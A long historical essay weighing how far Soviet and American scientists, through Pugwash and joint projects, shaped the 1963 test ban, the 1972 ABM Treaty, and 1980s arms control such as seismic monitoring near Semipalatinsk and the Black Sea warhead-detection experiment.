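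In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), Wiesner recalled that most of his colleagues never expected to carry out an inspection. They mainly wanted to stop opponents at home from saying that the Russians could be testing undetected. He thought five inspections would have been a good compromise, but senators were threatening to reject the treaty. In a letter that FAS reprinted, Dodd wrote that the administration had already conceded so much that its inspection system was a "hollow shell". According to Wiesner, Khrushchev told an American reporter that he had not dared go back to his colleagues, who would have said that Kennedy was playing him for a fool. That would make sense if Khrushchev believed he had already met an American offer.

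Neither Dean nor Wiesner blamed this misunderstanding on talks between scientists. Dean described an exchange between two officials, with a State Department colleague beside him, and mentioned the Pugwash reports only as something he distrusted. Scientists could still have added to the confusion. Before the Soviet tests of 1961, Kennedy had sent Wiesner to sound out the Russians he knew, and a Soviet scientist who heard the president's adviser say that five would do, or that the number hardly mattered, might well have reported it home as a hint. But this is only a possibility, and Dean's own vagueness is enough to explain the misunderstanding. Washington was unclear about much else too, and in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Wiesner complained in 1963 that the United States still had no clear position on many important details of the treaty.

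### What the treaty banned

On 25 July 1963 American, British and Soviet representatives in Moscow initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Their foreign ministers signed it eleven days later. That spring, the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* had explained that the United States could detect tests in the air and the sea from outside Soviet territory, and that only the detection of small underground tests was in doubt. So the three governments banned the tests they could already monitor, which required neither inspectors nor sealed instrument boxes. American seismologists did not place instruments near a Soviet test site until 1986.

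Underground testing continued, and a 1974 treaty only limited each test to 150 kilotons. Wiesner regarded the 1963 ban as a great success for public health that did nothing to slow the arms race. He thought the weapons laboratories and their allies had tolerated it because it did not slow the arms race. He said Kennedy was very disappointed.

Scientists' warnings about fallout did reach people with power (step 3 of the chain of influence), but much of the pressure came through the public. Women marched outside the White House, and Kennedy would tell Wiesner, "Your ladies are out there again." One rainy day in the Oval Office, Kennedy asked him where the fallout went, and Wiesner said that rain washed it out of the sky. Kennedy asked whether it was coming down outside at that moment, then rocked in his chair for a long time without speaking. National Security Archive documents also point to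 other motives for the test ban: pressure from allies, the state of the Soviet weapons programme, and the fear that more countries would get the bomb.

Scientists contributed much less to step 4, in which each government learned that the other was afraid too. Both leaders knew from secret studies what a thermonuclear war would do, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to one. That December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the end of the crisis made it possible to settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. Wiesner, who had reason to credit scientists, also thought the crisis had made serious talks possible.

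Pugwash (1964) claimed that its discussions had closely matched the ideas at the Geneva disarmament talks, but they could also have matched because delegates brought their governments' ideas with them. The proposal for sealed stations is a better test of Pugwash's influence because it is easier to trace. In November 1961 Moscow refused all inspection. A year later, within about three months of the two Pugwash meetings in England, it was offering automatic stations and a few visits. This sequence fits the first three steps on the Soviet side, from a joint idea among scientists to a leader's adoption of it. But Khrushchev had other reasons to change course. The missile crisis fell between the meetings and the offer, and a few sealed stations were an attractive substitute for the larger number of inspectors Washington wanted.

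## Did American scientists persuade Soviet leaders that missile defence was dangerous?

The sealed stations never made it into a treaty, but in May 1972 Washington and Moscow signed the ABM Treaty, which scientists on both sides regarded as partly their own work. It let each country defend only two places against missiles, its capital and one missile base, and in 1974 the two governments cut that to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In effect, each government had promised to leave most of its people exposed to the other's missiles. Few governments would come up with that unaided, which raises the question of who thought of it first and how it reached Moscow.

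### An American idea

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea to an American epistemic community. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on theories and models. The people who built those models included economists and mathematicians at RAND and physicists who had worked in the wartime weapons laboratories. By about 1960 many of them agreed that total disarmament was out of reach for the time being. They turned to strategic stability, in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. On Adler's account, these experts worked out arms control, the American government adopted it as its basis for negotiation, and the Soviet side then learned it from the Americans. He concedes that the community was several factions with enough in common to unite against rivals such as the strategists who thought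 a country could win a nuclear war.

The ideas spread quickly in the United States. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted a special issue to arms control, and the book version sold 20,000 copies and went into a second printing. A government study in the late 1950s had introduced Wiesner to the subject and convinced him that no defence could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, came to describe the arms race as an "action-reaction phenomenon". Most senior military officers found the new theories odd, because the theories seemed to imply that the United States should not target Soviet missiles or defend its own cities.

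The scientists had access to the government. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* records Wiesner and three other veteran scientific advisers discussing ABMs with McNamara and the military chiefs. But later that year Johnson's administration decided to build a light system, mainly against China, and Nixon redesigned it to protect missile silos. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured ABMs, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence or advised the government part-time were against him. The scientists were winning the argument, but the government kept building, so Adler's second stage was still incomplete when the third began.

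### Why a shield could make war more likely

Ruina, an electrical engineer who became one of the main American critics of ABMs, explained the starting point in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986*. In an ordinary bombing campaign, a defence that shoots down a tenth of the attackers on each raid is useful, because it cuts a fleet of 100 bombers to 90 after one raid and 81 after two. But one bomber with one nuclear bomb can destroy a city, so a defence against nuclear attack has to be almost perfect to protect anybody.

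The more surprising claim is that a good defence would be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 1,000 warheads and that a surprise attack would destroy 600 of them. It believes that landing 200 warheads on its rival is enough to deter an attack, so the 400 survivors are twice what it needs. Then the rival builds 300 interceptors, each of which always stops one warhead.

| | No interceptors | 300 perfect interceptors |
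|---|---|---|
| Warheads that land if the state fires first | 1,000 | 700 |
| Warheads that land if the rival fires first | 400 | 100 |

With its rival's interceptors in place, the state can no longer deter an attack, because if it waits to be attacked it can land only 100 warheads in return, half of what it needs.

In a crisis the state therefore has a strong reason to fire before it loses its weapons, because by doing so it can land seven times as many warheads. The rival knows this, and knows that by striking first it would face 100 warheads instead of 700. Each side's fear that the other will strike gives it a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war. Strategists call the absence of such incentives crisis stability.

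The state will also want more warheads. It needs 500 to survive an attack to get 200 past the interceptors, and if 40 per cent survive, that takes an arsenal of 1,250. To land 400, as it could before, it needs 700 survivors and an arsenal of 1,750, which means building two and a half new warheads for each interceptor. The rival then faces a bigger arsenal and has reason to build more warheads and interceptors of its own.

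No interceptor is perfect, and cheap decoys could defeat even perfect ones. If each of the 400 surviving missiles releases one convincing decoy along with its warhead, the interceptors face 800 objects and can't tell which are real. On average, they waste half of their 300 shots on decoys and stop 150 warheads. The other 250 get through, which is enough to deter an attack.

Since critics of ABMs said that decoys could easily beat a shield, they had to explain why anyone would fear one. They answered that military planners cannot be sure how well the other side's shield works, so they assume the worst. If the 300 interceptors would really stop only 100 warheads, 300 warheads would still get through and deterrence would hold, but a planner who cannot test this will ask for the extra warheads anyway. American planners behaved much like this. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History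 Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), American war plans opened with massive attacks on the Soviet ABM system, even after the treaty had limited it.

The argument assumes that a state wants its weapons for retaliation, but in the early 1960s the Soviet military still meant to strike first if an American attack looked imminent. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which favours American missile defence, objects that people repeat the action–reaction story largely because they know so little of the history. It has a point about the years after 1972, when the Soviet stockpile kept growing fast even though there were almost no American defences to overwhelm. The claim about crises doesn't depend on the action–reaction story, but nobody has been able to test it.

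### From Udaipur to the Soviet Foreign Ministry

The usual account of how Soviet scientists came to see missile defence as dangerous begins at Udaipur in India, where Pugwash met from 27 January to 1 February 1964. Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper there on missile defence and the arms race. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), assembles most of the evidence about the head of the Soviet delegation, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In January he was deeply sceptical, but later that year he seemed more sympathetic. Two Americans who had met him before and after attributed the change to the informal meetings in between.

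The main setting for such meetings was the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, a new bilateral group that its American organisers had been trying to start since 1961. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, the Harvard chemist Paul Doty took over as chair in 1963, the Ford Foundation funded it, and Millionshchikov secured the cooperation of the Soviet Academy. The group first met in June 1964 for two weeks of off-the-record talks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the project lasted until 1975. It was smaller than a Pugwash conference, and the same few people could return to the same problem.

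American officials were making the same case, and they had started first. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. On 16 January 1964, eleven days before the Udaipur conference opened, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, took Dobrynin to lunch and proposed that both countries give up building major ABM systems. He estimated that one would cost $15 billion to $20 billion. This fits Adler's thesis, since American experts had already won over officials like Foster, but it means that Moscow would have heard the argument without Pugwash.

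The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalls in *On Libya Antimissile defense* (2023) that the leadership's position was "naively simple: defense is good, offense is evil". His superior at the Foreign Ministry, Kirill Novikov, thought that a shield over the whole country was practically impossible and that trying to build one would only provoke the Americans into adding missiles. Novikov told him to collect every American approach on the subject, and the file grew to include Foster's proposal, an appeal to a deputy foreign minister, and approaches to well-known Soviet scholars who took part in Pugwash.

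In late 1965 or early 1966 Timerbaev raised the matter with the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who understood it at once and signed a request for the Politburo to order a review. Aleksandr Shchukin, an academician and one of the chief advocates of the Soviet ABM programme, then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times to ask him, with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans about limiting ABMs together with offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

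Timerbaev told this story some forty years later, and he credits Novikov, who had understood the problem for himself. Still, the story is the clearest sign that what Americans told Pugwash scientists reached people who could act on it. The evidence is modest, because the scientists' reports were one part of a file that would have existed without them.

### Kosygin and the academicians in 1967

The Soviet position hardly changed in public. Johnson and McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, to begin talks on ABMs at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) calls this the first time the United States had argued to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defence. The British foreign secretary had already raised the matter with Kosygin in London that February, according to a record in the National Security Archive (1967).

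*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarises the American record of the Glassboro summit. Kosygin blamed the world's tension on the unreasonable growth of offensive weapons, not on ABMs. Over lunch on the first day he complained that a recent speech by McNamara took a "commercial approach", and that afternoon he said he was still shocked by McNamara's remark that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. In the American theory, this difference in cost was the main reason defence could not win. Kosygin, whose country had lost millions of people to an invasion, heard it as a calculation about money.

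But Kosygin told McNamara that he would agree with him on limiting ABMs if the Americans would consider offensive and defensive weapons together, as Dobrynin had proposed to Foster the year before. McNamara and Johnson replied that they wanted to discuss both. Vietnam was the harder obstacle at Glassboro, since Kosygin saw no real prospect of disarmament while the war went on.

At a Pugwash conference the same year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official opposed them. According to Evangelista, political leaders in Moscow took notice. Soviet delegates needed official permission to attend, so their open disagreement in front of foreigners suggests that the leadership had not yet settled the question.

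The best evidence of what the scientists themselves thought comes from a meeting of the study group in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. Seven Americans attended, including Doty, Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), they had met officials from the State Department and the arms control agency three weeks earlier, and nearly all of the group thought the most useful result would be to get Moscow into official talks.

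The American minutes, in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, make it hard to believe that Millionshchikov had simply adopted the American view in 1964. He recalled Ruina's call that year for a ban on missile defences and said that the Soviet side had opposed it without thinking it worth analysing. After the destruction of the Second World War, he said, they could not have put such an idea to their own public, "let alone to ourselves". He was pleased that the Americans had changed and were now willing to discuss offence and defence together, which two other Soviet delegates, one of them Shchukin, also called new. When Millionshchikov considered taking the American questions to a Soviet leader, he said that the leader would examine him like a student and that he didn't yet have the answers.

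Millionshchikov may have been choosing his words carefully, since observers, some of them Soviet officials, sat at the back of the room without joining the discussion. He also put on the agenda "ways of reducing" ABM systems and keeping them "thin", an odd item for someone who still saw nothing wrong with them. Most likely, by 1967 he accepted limits on ABMs as long as offensive weapons were part of the bargain. That was some distance from both his own view and the American proposal in 1964, and the Americans had moved towards him.

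Other Soviet delegates contested the theory itself. Anatoly Blagonravov argued that engineers would go on improving offensive missiles whether or not anyone built defences, although he conceded that defences could affect how many missiles a country wanted. Shchukin answered the American idea that light defences were harmless. He said a system too thin to affect the balance would be a cobweb that could not stop a missile attack. Wiesner conceded that if both countries gave up all their offensive weapons under inspection, ABMs might be useful insurance against the few that a cheat could build in secret. But he thought ABMs would be extremely unsettling if each side kept a small deterrent.

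The two sides ended by agreeing on a list of questions for further study: whether their countries could find acceptable limits on ABMs, and whether each could hold only enough weapons to retaliate. The second question came directly from the American theory, and Soviet academicians were now willing to put their names to it, though only as a question.

### The 1972 treaty

After Glassboro the governments moved faster than the scientists. In mid-1968 Johnson and Kosygin agreed by letter to open talks on limiting both offensive weapons and missile defences, and announced this on 1 July, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not begin until late 1969. In May 1972 the two countries signed the resulting ABM Treaty, along with an interim agreement that capped offensive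 missiles. Together these gave Moscow the link between offensive and defensive limits it had wanted since 1966, and Washington the strict limit on defence it had wanted since 1964.

By then Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser. That June he told members of Congress, in remarks published by the National Security Archive, that limiting ABMs "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". Doty and Ruina had made this argument in front of him in Moscow. But the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* says that top officials in the Nixon administration valued the treaty because it might hold back the Soviet nuclear threat. They had a national interest in signing, and the scientists' argument also supported signing.

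### How good is the evidence that scientists moved the Kremlin?

Several participants later said that they had. In 1989 the physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in Physics Today's *Arms control physics* that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, had helped to persuade their government after the 1964 talks. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a 1983 letter in which a group of Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s, which fits the Moscow minutes better than 1964 does. Gell-Mann claimed less. He said in an interview for Web of Stories that the idea of banning large ABM systems apparently "caught hold a little bit in both governments" after his colleagues had spoken to officials.

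Millionshchikov made the boldest claim for Pugwash's influence. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a report he drafted for the Soviet Academy in September 1972, which lists six treaties and agreements that he thought had grown out of Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty and the 1963 test ban. But he wrote the report to justify continued government support, so he had reason to exaggerate. At the Moscow meeting five years earlier, his fellow delegate Aleksandr Vinogradov had said that none of Pugwash's proposals had been implemented.

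Evangelista's own evidence is mainly that the scientists had access to Soviet leaders. Those who went to Pugwash had personal and institutional ties to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the commission that dealt with arms control, and Soviet leaders respected eminent scientists. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy, who gave lunch to the American visitors in December 1967, argued for a policy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive missiles. Officials who sat in on the discussions, and the KGB, also kept the government informed of what its delegates heard. Finally, Soviet leaders began to explain their position in terms of strategic stability, in public and in private talks with the Americans, in the same years that the scientists were arguing for it.

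That is a good circumstantial case, but there is very little evidence that any scientist took the argument directly to a leader. Soviet secrecy would have hidden such conversations, so the lack of evidence doesn't count for much against Evangelista, but the decisive step still has to be inferred. Leaders who wanted a deal also had reason to use the Americans' arguments, whether or not they believed them.

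A rival explanation is that Soviet leaders accepted the treaty because their ABMs did not work. According to Timerbaev, American missiles that each carried several warheads could easily have overcome the system around Moscow. If Soviet leaders knew this, they gave up little by signing the treaty, especially as it let them keep that system. They could have learned it from their own engineers, without Pugwash.

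A second explanation is that Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an agreement for its own sake. Adler himself lists other Soviet motives, including better relations with the West, recognition as an equal of the United States, and money for the civilian economy. He adds that Moscow thought the Americans had a strong lead in technology. This deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the American programme began between the Glassboro summit in June 1967 and the start of SALT in 1969. A ban would have stopped only the Soviet system at the time of Glassboro, but by 1969 it would also have stopped an American one that might turn out better.

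If that was Moscow's reason, the two governments did not fully come to share a view of the danger. Fear of the other side's interceptors is the ordinary fear of a rival's weapon. The American scientists wanted each government to see interceptors as a danger to both sides, whoever owned them, and so to regret its own as much as its rival's.

The third is that Soviet leaders got the argument from American officials, who had been making it since January 1964 and continued to make it at SALT. Evangelista's best reply is that Soviet leaders might have trusted the argument more when it came from their own scientists. Kosygin suspected an accounting trick when McNamara urged Moscow to give up a weapon in which it was ahead, but he might have been more receptive to a Soviet academician who had argued with the Americans for years and come to agree with them. This is plausible, and it is the strongest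 reason to think that the scientists added something, but no document shows a Soviet leader reasoning that way.

The six claims below separate what people usually run together when they credit Pugwash with the treaty. The verdicts differ a good deal.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The meetings produced the idea. | None. The Americans arrived with it. |
| They changed what Soviet scientists wanted. | Strong for several people, although the date and extent are uncertain. |
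| Those scientists would not have changed their minds otherwise. | Weak. Some Soviet critics of ABMs never went to Pugwash, and had read American writings or thought it through alone. |
| The scientists passed the argument on, and it moved their government. | Timerbaev documents some passing on. The effect on leaders is an inference. |
| The meetings built trust and let the governments exchange information. | Strong for trust among scientists. None for information about plans. |
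| They helped to find terms that both sides could accept. | Weak. Both governments were already discussing the package of offence and defence. |

In December 1967 the American delegate George Rathjens pleaded with the Soviet delegates to explain what their defences and new missiles were for, because Washington would otherwise assume the worst. They gave no explanation. Neither side's scientists could show the other side what their own government intended (step 4 of the chain of influence). That had to wait for the SALT negotiations, where the two governments could make binding commitments.

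The best evidence of whether the scientists deserve credit would be what Brezhnev and his colleagues believed about their own ABMs when they chose a negotiating position. If they thought Soviet engineers would soon build a system that worked, they gave up something valuable, and the scientists' warning is the best explanation. If they had already decided the system would not work, they would probably have signed the ABM Treaty without the warning. Evangelista thinks a good deal of optimism about the system remained. The evidence is unclear, and the two possibilities look about equally likely.

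## What did Soviet and American scientists achieve together in the 1980s?

The ABM Treaty had calmed much of the argument over missile defence. President Reagan reopened the argument on 23 March 1983, when he asked American scientists for a shield that would make Soviet missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme on weapons to destroy missiles in flight, including lasers and particle beams in orbit.

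When a few Soviet and American scientists began to work together, tension between their governments was at its highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Three of them, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), tell the story in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, and they have reason to think well of their own work. But Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official who dealt with the defence industry, kept copies of Kremlin papers from those years. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, and Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, both draw on them. This leaves more evidence for checking the scientists' claims than there is for the ABM Treaty.

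### An answer to Star Wars

The leading Soviet figure was Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who had developed high-powered lasers and was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. After Reagan's speech he organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. His deputies were Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Space Research Institute, the physicist and television presenter Sergei Kapitsa, and Andrei Kokoshin, a military historian. The committee wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which von Hippel chaired, replied in April 1983 that it wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. FAS leaders flew to Moscow that November.

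Velikhov had unusual access to power. In December 1984 the Central Committee invited him to accompany one of its younger members, Mikhail Gorbachev, on a trip to Britain. Three months later Gorbachev became the Soviet leader, and Velikhov became a close adviser.

His committee advised against copying SDI. In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study that urged an "asymmetric response", meaning cheap ways to defeat the American system. A defence in orbit works best if it hits a missile in its first few minutes, while its engines are burning and before it has released its warheads and decoys. Faster-burning engines shorten that time, and spinning the missile spreads a laser's heat around its skin. The laser stations would be huge satellites, which a much smaller weapon could destroy. According to Physics Today, the American physicist Richard Garwin played a key role in explaining such weaknesses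 to the Soviet scientists.

Hoffman says that Gorbachev took the advice. Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009) summarises Hoffman's case that in 1985 Velikhov urged Gorbachev not to match Reagan's programme and argued for the asymmetric answer instead. Podvig's documents complicate this account. Velikhov had chaired an official review, which concluded that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Yet on 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, including space-based lasers and space mines. The defence industry had proposed them, and the doubters in the leadership had no alternative plan. Although the programmes had been approved five months earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'* quoted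 Velikhov that December as saying that Moscow was "not getting involved in any adventures" of that kind.

Moscow chose the cheap alternative, countermeasures against SDI, only after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where Gorbachev offered deep cuts in missiles and then withdrew the offer because Reagan would not limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked for this work to go faster, and in July 1987 the military and industry presented a full programme. One idea was to give the largest Soviet missile eight separate second stages, so that a defence would face eight targets instead of one early in the flight. Moscow never deployed these measures, but Podvig thinks the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to cut their missiles while SDI continued. By September 1987 engineers had stopped work on the laser spacecraft.

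The committee was right early, and its view became policy about three years later. It is harder to say how much the committee contributed to that change. Some of the countermeasure projects dated from 1984 or before, and missile designers could work out how to protect their missiles without its advice.

Scientists may have had a quicker success on a smaller matter, anti-satellite weapons. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov halted his country's tests of these weapons. Podvig regards this partly as a response to scientists campaigning against them, including Garwin and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

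The two countries' scientists did not reach a common view of the danger from space weapons that could strike the ground. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, notes that Sagdeev and Kokoshin's study devoted a chapter to these weapons and warned that they would be especially effective in a surprise attack. Gorbachev repeated this fear in a letter to Reagan in June 1985. In March 1986 Garwin and two other American physicists told the State Department that lasers in orbit could blind people and damage parked aircraft, but would be far less useful than the nuclear missiles the United States already had. Reagan told Gorbachev much the same at Reykjavik. Gorbachev had already answered this argument in his letter, where he wrote that a state judges a weapon by what it can do, whatever its owner says it is for. The governments largely agreed on the physics but disagreed about how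 far to trust each other's intentions, a question on which the physicists had no special expertise.

### Listening for bombs in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited Washington to do the same. Reagan's officials refused, arguing among other things that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. The same objection had kept such tests out of the 1963 treaty.

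That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that private scientists could do the monitoring. The physicist Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had been working on a similar plan. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), von Hippel says that Velikhov may have got the idea from Cochran through Kokoshin. Velikhov, von Hippel and Cochran met at a workshop in Moscow the following May. On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

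The method depends on a difference between earthquakes and bombs. An earthquake is a slip along a fault that may be kilometres long, and it lasts for seconds, so it gives out most of its energy as slow vibrations. A bomb goes off almost instantly in one small place and gives out proportionally more fast ones. Von Hippel had a good illustration, which he showed to Gorbachev in July 1986. On 14 September 1979 an array of seismometers in Norway recorded a large earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. In the band between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations a second, the earthquake is all that anyone can see. Between 3.2 and 5.2 it fades, and a sharp spike stands out that came from a half-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres away. (Von Hippel called this a chemical explosion in 2013 and a nuclear test in 2026. It was half a kiloton either way.)

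High-frequency vibrations die away sooner as they travel, so instruments close to a test site can pick up much smaller explosions. The American team therefore chose seismometers that could record high frequencies and later placed them in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The seismologists also set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the local rock carried vibrations.

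The Americans arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July 1986, six weeks after the agreement. Von Hippel recounts that when Velikhov briefed the Politburo and many members objected, Gorbachev asked him whether the project should go ahead. Velikhov replied, "Sorry boss", and said the Americans were already there. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) suggests a more orderly process. Also dated 9 July, it approved the project on the basis of a memo that the foreign minister, the defence minister and four others had signed two weeks before. It also told the propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. Perhaps the Politburo argued about it again later, or perhaps the story was embellished over time. Hoffman agrees that the military strongly opposed the project, and it won one large concession: the instruments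 would be turned off if Soviet testing resumed.

Because of that clause, the stations could help show that the site was quiet during the moratorium, but they could not measure a Soviet nuclear test. They also did not cover the other Soviet test site, in the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. On 1 August 1986 a tremor occurred there, in an area with few earthquakes. Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that stations in the region could not settle what it was, and that records from distant stations eventually showed it was an earthquake. The project's main result was political. The Soviet government had let foreigners put instruments beside a secret test site, which American opponents of a ban had long doubted it would do.

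In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as Moscow did the same, and Cochran recalls that his team's briefing changed the minds of several moderate Democrats. The Reagan administration resisted, and the measure did not become law. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Cochran had told reporters in July 1986 that he expected Soviet seismologists in Nevada by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, but they did not arrive until 1988.

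Congress forced a halt to American tests in 1992, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. The treaty is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it needs, including the United States, have not ratified it. Von Hippel and his colleagues trace the treaty back to the work in Kazakhstan. The connection is real, since some of the same congressional allies worked on the bill to halt testing for six years, but by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and the case for new warheads was much weaker.

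The effect on official talks is also uncertain. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, credits it with restarting stalled negotiations on testing, partly because the measurements undermined American charges that Moscow had exceeded the agreed limit on the size of tests. Van der Vink and Paine, who followed the same negotiations, found that opponents of a ban exaggerated the uncertainties in seismology and presented them as a fatal flaw. Paine was a congressional ally of the project, so he isn't neutral. If he is right, better seismometers could persuade only people who were worried about cheating, and some officials just wanted to go on testing.

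### The radar and the lasers

Washington had a better case about a large radar the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could not guide interceptors over its territory. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland, and American officials said it was meant to manage a missile defence.

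In September 1987, just after Cochran had brought three members of Congress back to Moscow from the seismic stations, Velikhov called to say that they would leave for Siberia at midnight to see the radar. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs without being stopped. They saw that the building had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions, and they worked out from the spacing of the receivers that the radar's wavelength was too long for guiding interceptors. Moscow was right that the radar was for early warning, but its location still violated the treaty, as Washington had said.

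Neither government learned much from the visit. Hoffman found that a CIA report of June 1986 had already described the radar's purpose correctly and explained that the builders had chosen the site to save money. The agency kept the report secret until 2000. On the Soviet side, Kataev had admitted the violation in an internal memo in December 1986. The visit brought both facts to the attention of Congress and the press, and after that it was harder for either government to maintain its version.

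Within seven weeks, on 23 October, Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction would stop for a year. Shultz wanted the radar torn down. Soviet ministers first tried to get something in return, and the defence industry proposed turning the radar into an international scientific instrument. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation, and demolition began. American officials had been pressing the complaint before Velikhov arranged the visit, and they deserve a good part of the credit.

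Velikhov had first wanted to open another site, Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan. A 1985 Pentagon booklet had pictured a beam weapon there firing into the sky. In February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to the site. The Central Committee's staff advised against it because visitors would see how old the equipment was, and the leadership refused. When von Hippel and Cochran got there in July 1989, they found a few ruby lasers with a total output of about 100 watts and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser. An American weapons expert who saw the pictures called the lasers "toys". The United States was then testing one in the megawatt range.

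The Soviet government had been too embarrassed to admit that the weapon did not work, while the Pentagon used American fear of it to win money from Congress. The visit corrected that false fear rather than creating a shared one, but it came too late to affect the main decisions on SDI.

### Neutrons on the Black Sea

The warhead project began with a mistake. Moscow wanted the next arms treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. American negotiators replied that inspectors could not tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without intruding too far. In 1987 the director of a Soviet institute told Velikhov that he could find warheads from miles away. Neutrons from a warhead would turn some of the argon in the air into radioactive argon-41, so a ship carrying nuclear weapons would leave a faint trail. Sagdeev wanted to calculate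 first whether anyone could detect so weak a signal. Velikhov agreed, but he had direct access to Gorbachev and had already told him, and Gorbachev announced a breakthrough to the world. Several Soviet scientists, including the head of a weapons laboratory, wrote to Gorbachev that the idea could not work, but officials kept the letter from him.

Sagdeev then asked von Hippel to help put it right, and they set up a joint study. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a joint Soviet and American paper, calculated that neutron or gamma-ray counters could detect an ordinary unshielded warhead from a few tens of metres. Velikhov got permission to test this on a real warhead.

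On 5 July 1989, Soviet and American scientists tested radiation detectors on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, which lay off Yalta with a single nuclear cruise missile in a forward launcher. Plutonium in a warhead always contains a little plutonium-240, which emits neutrons as its atoms split spontaneously. A Soviet helicopter carrying neutron counters flew past the ship, and at 30 metres the count rose eight standard deviations above the background, which would almost never happen by chance. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the system. Von Hippel and colleagues put its maximum range at 70 metres, while Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) puts it at 76. The American instrument, which measured gamma rays, worked only from right beside the launcher, and the argon detector failed.

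Members of the Soviet team then revealed that they had already flown the helicopter past American warships, and showed pictures of sailors waving at it.

The experiment showed that a detector could find a plutonium warhead in a launcher on deck. Cochran did not think it could find one in a submarine or deep inside an aircraft carrier, and shielding would also have prevented detection. The American navy objected to the experiment, partly because it never said which of its ships carried nuclear weapons and did not want Soviet inspectors to ask for the same access.

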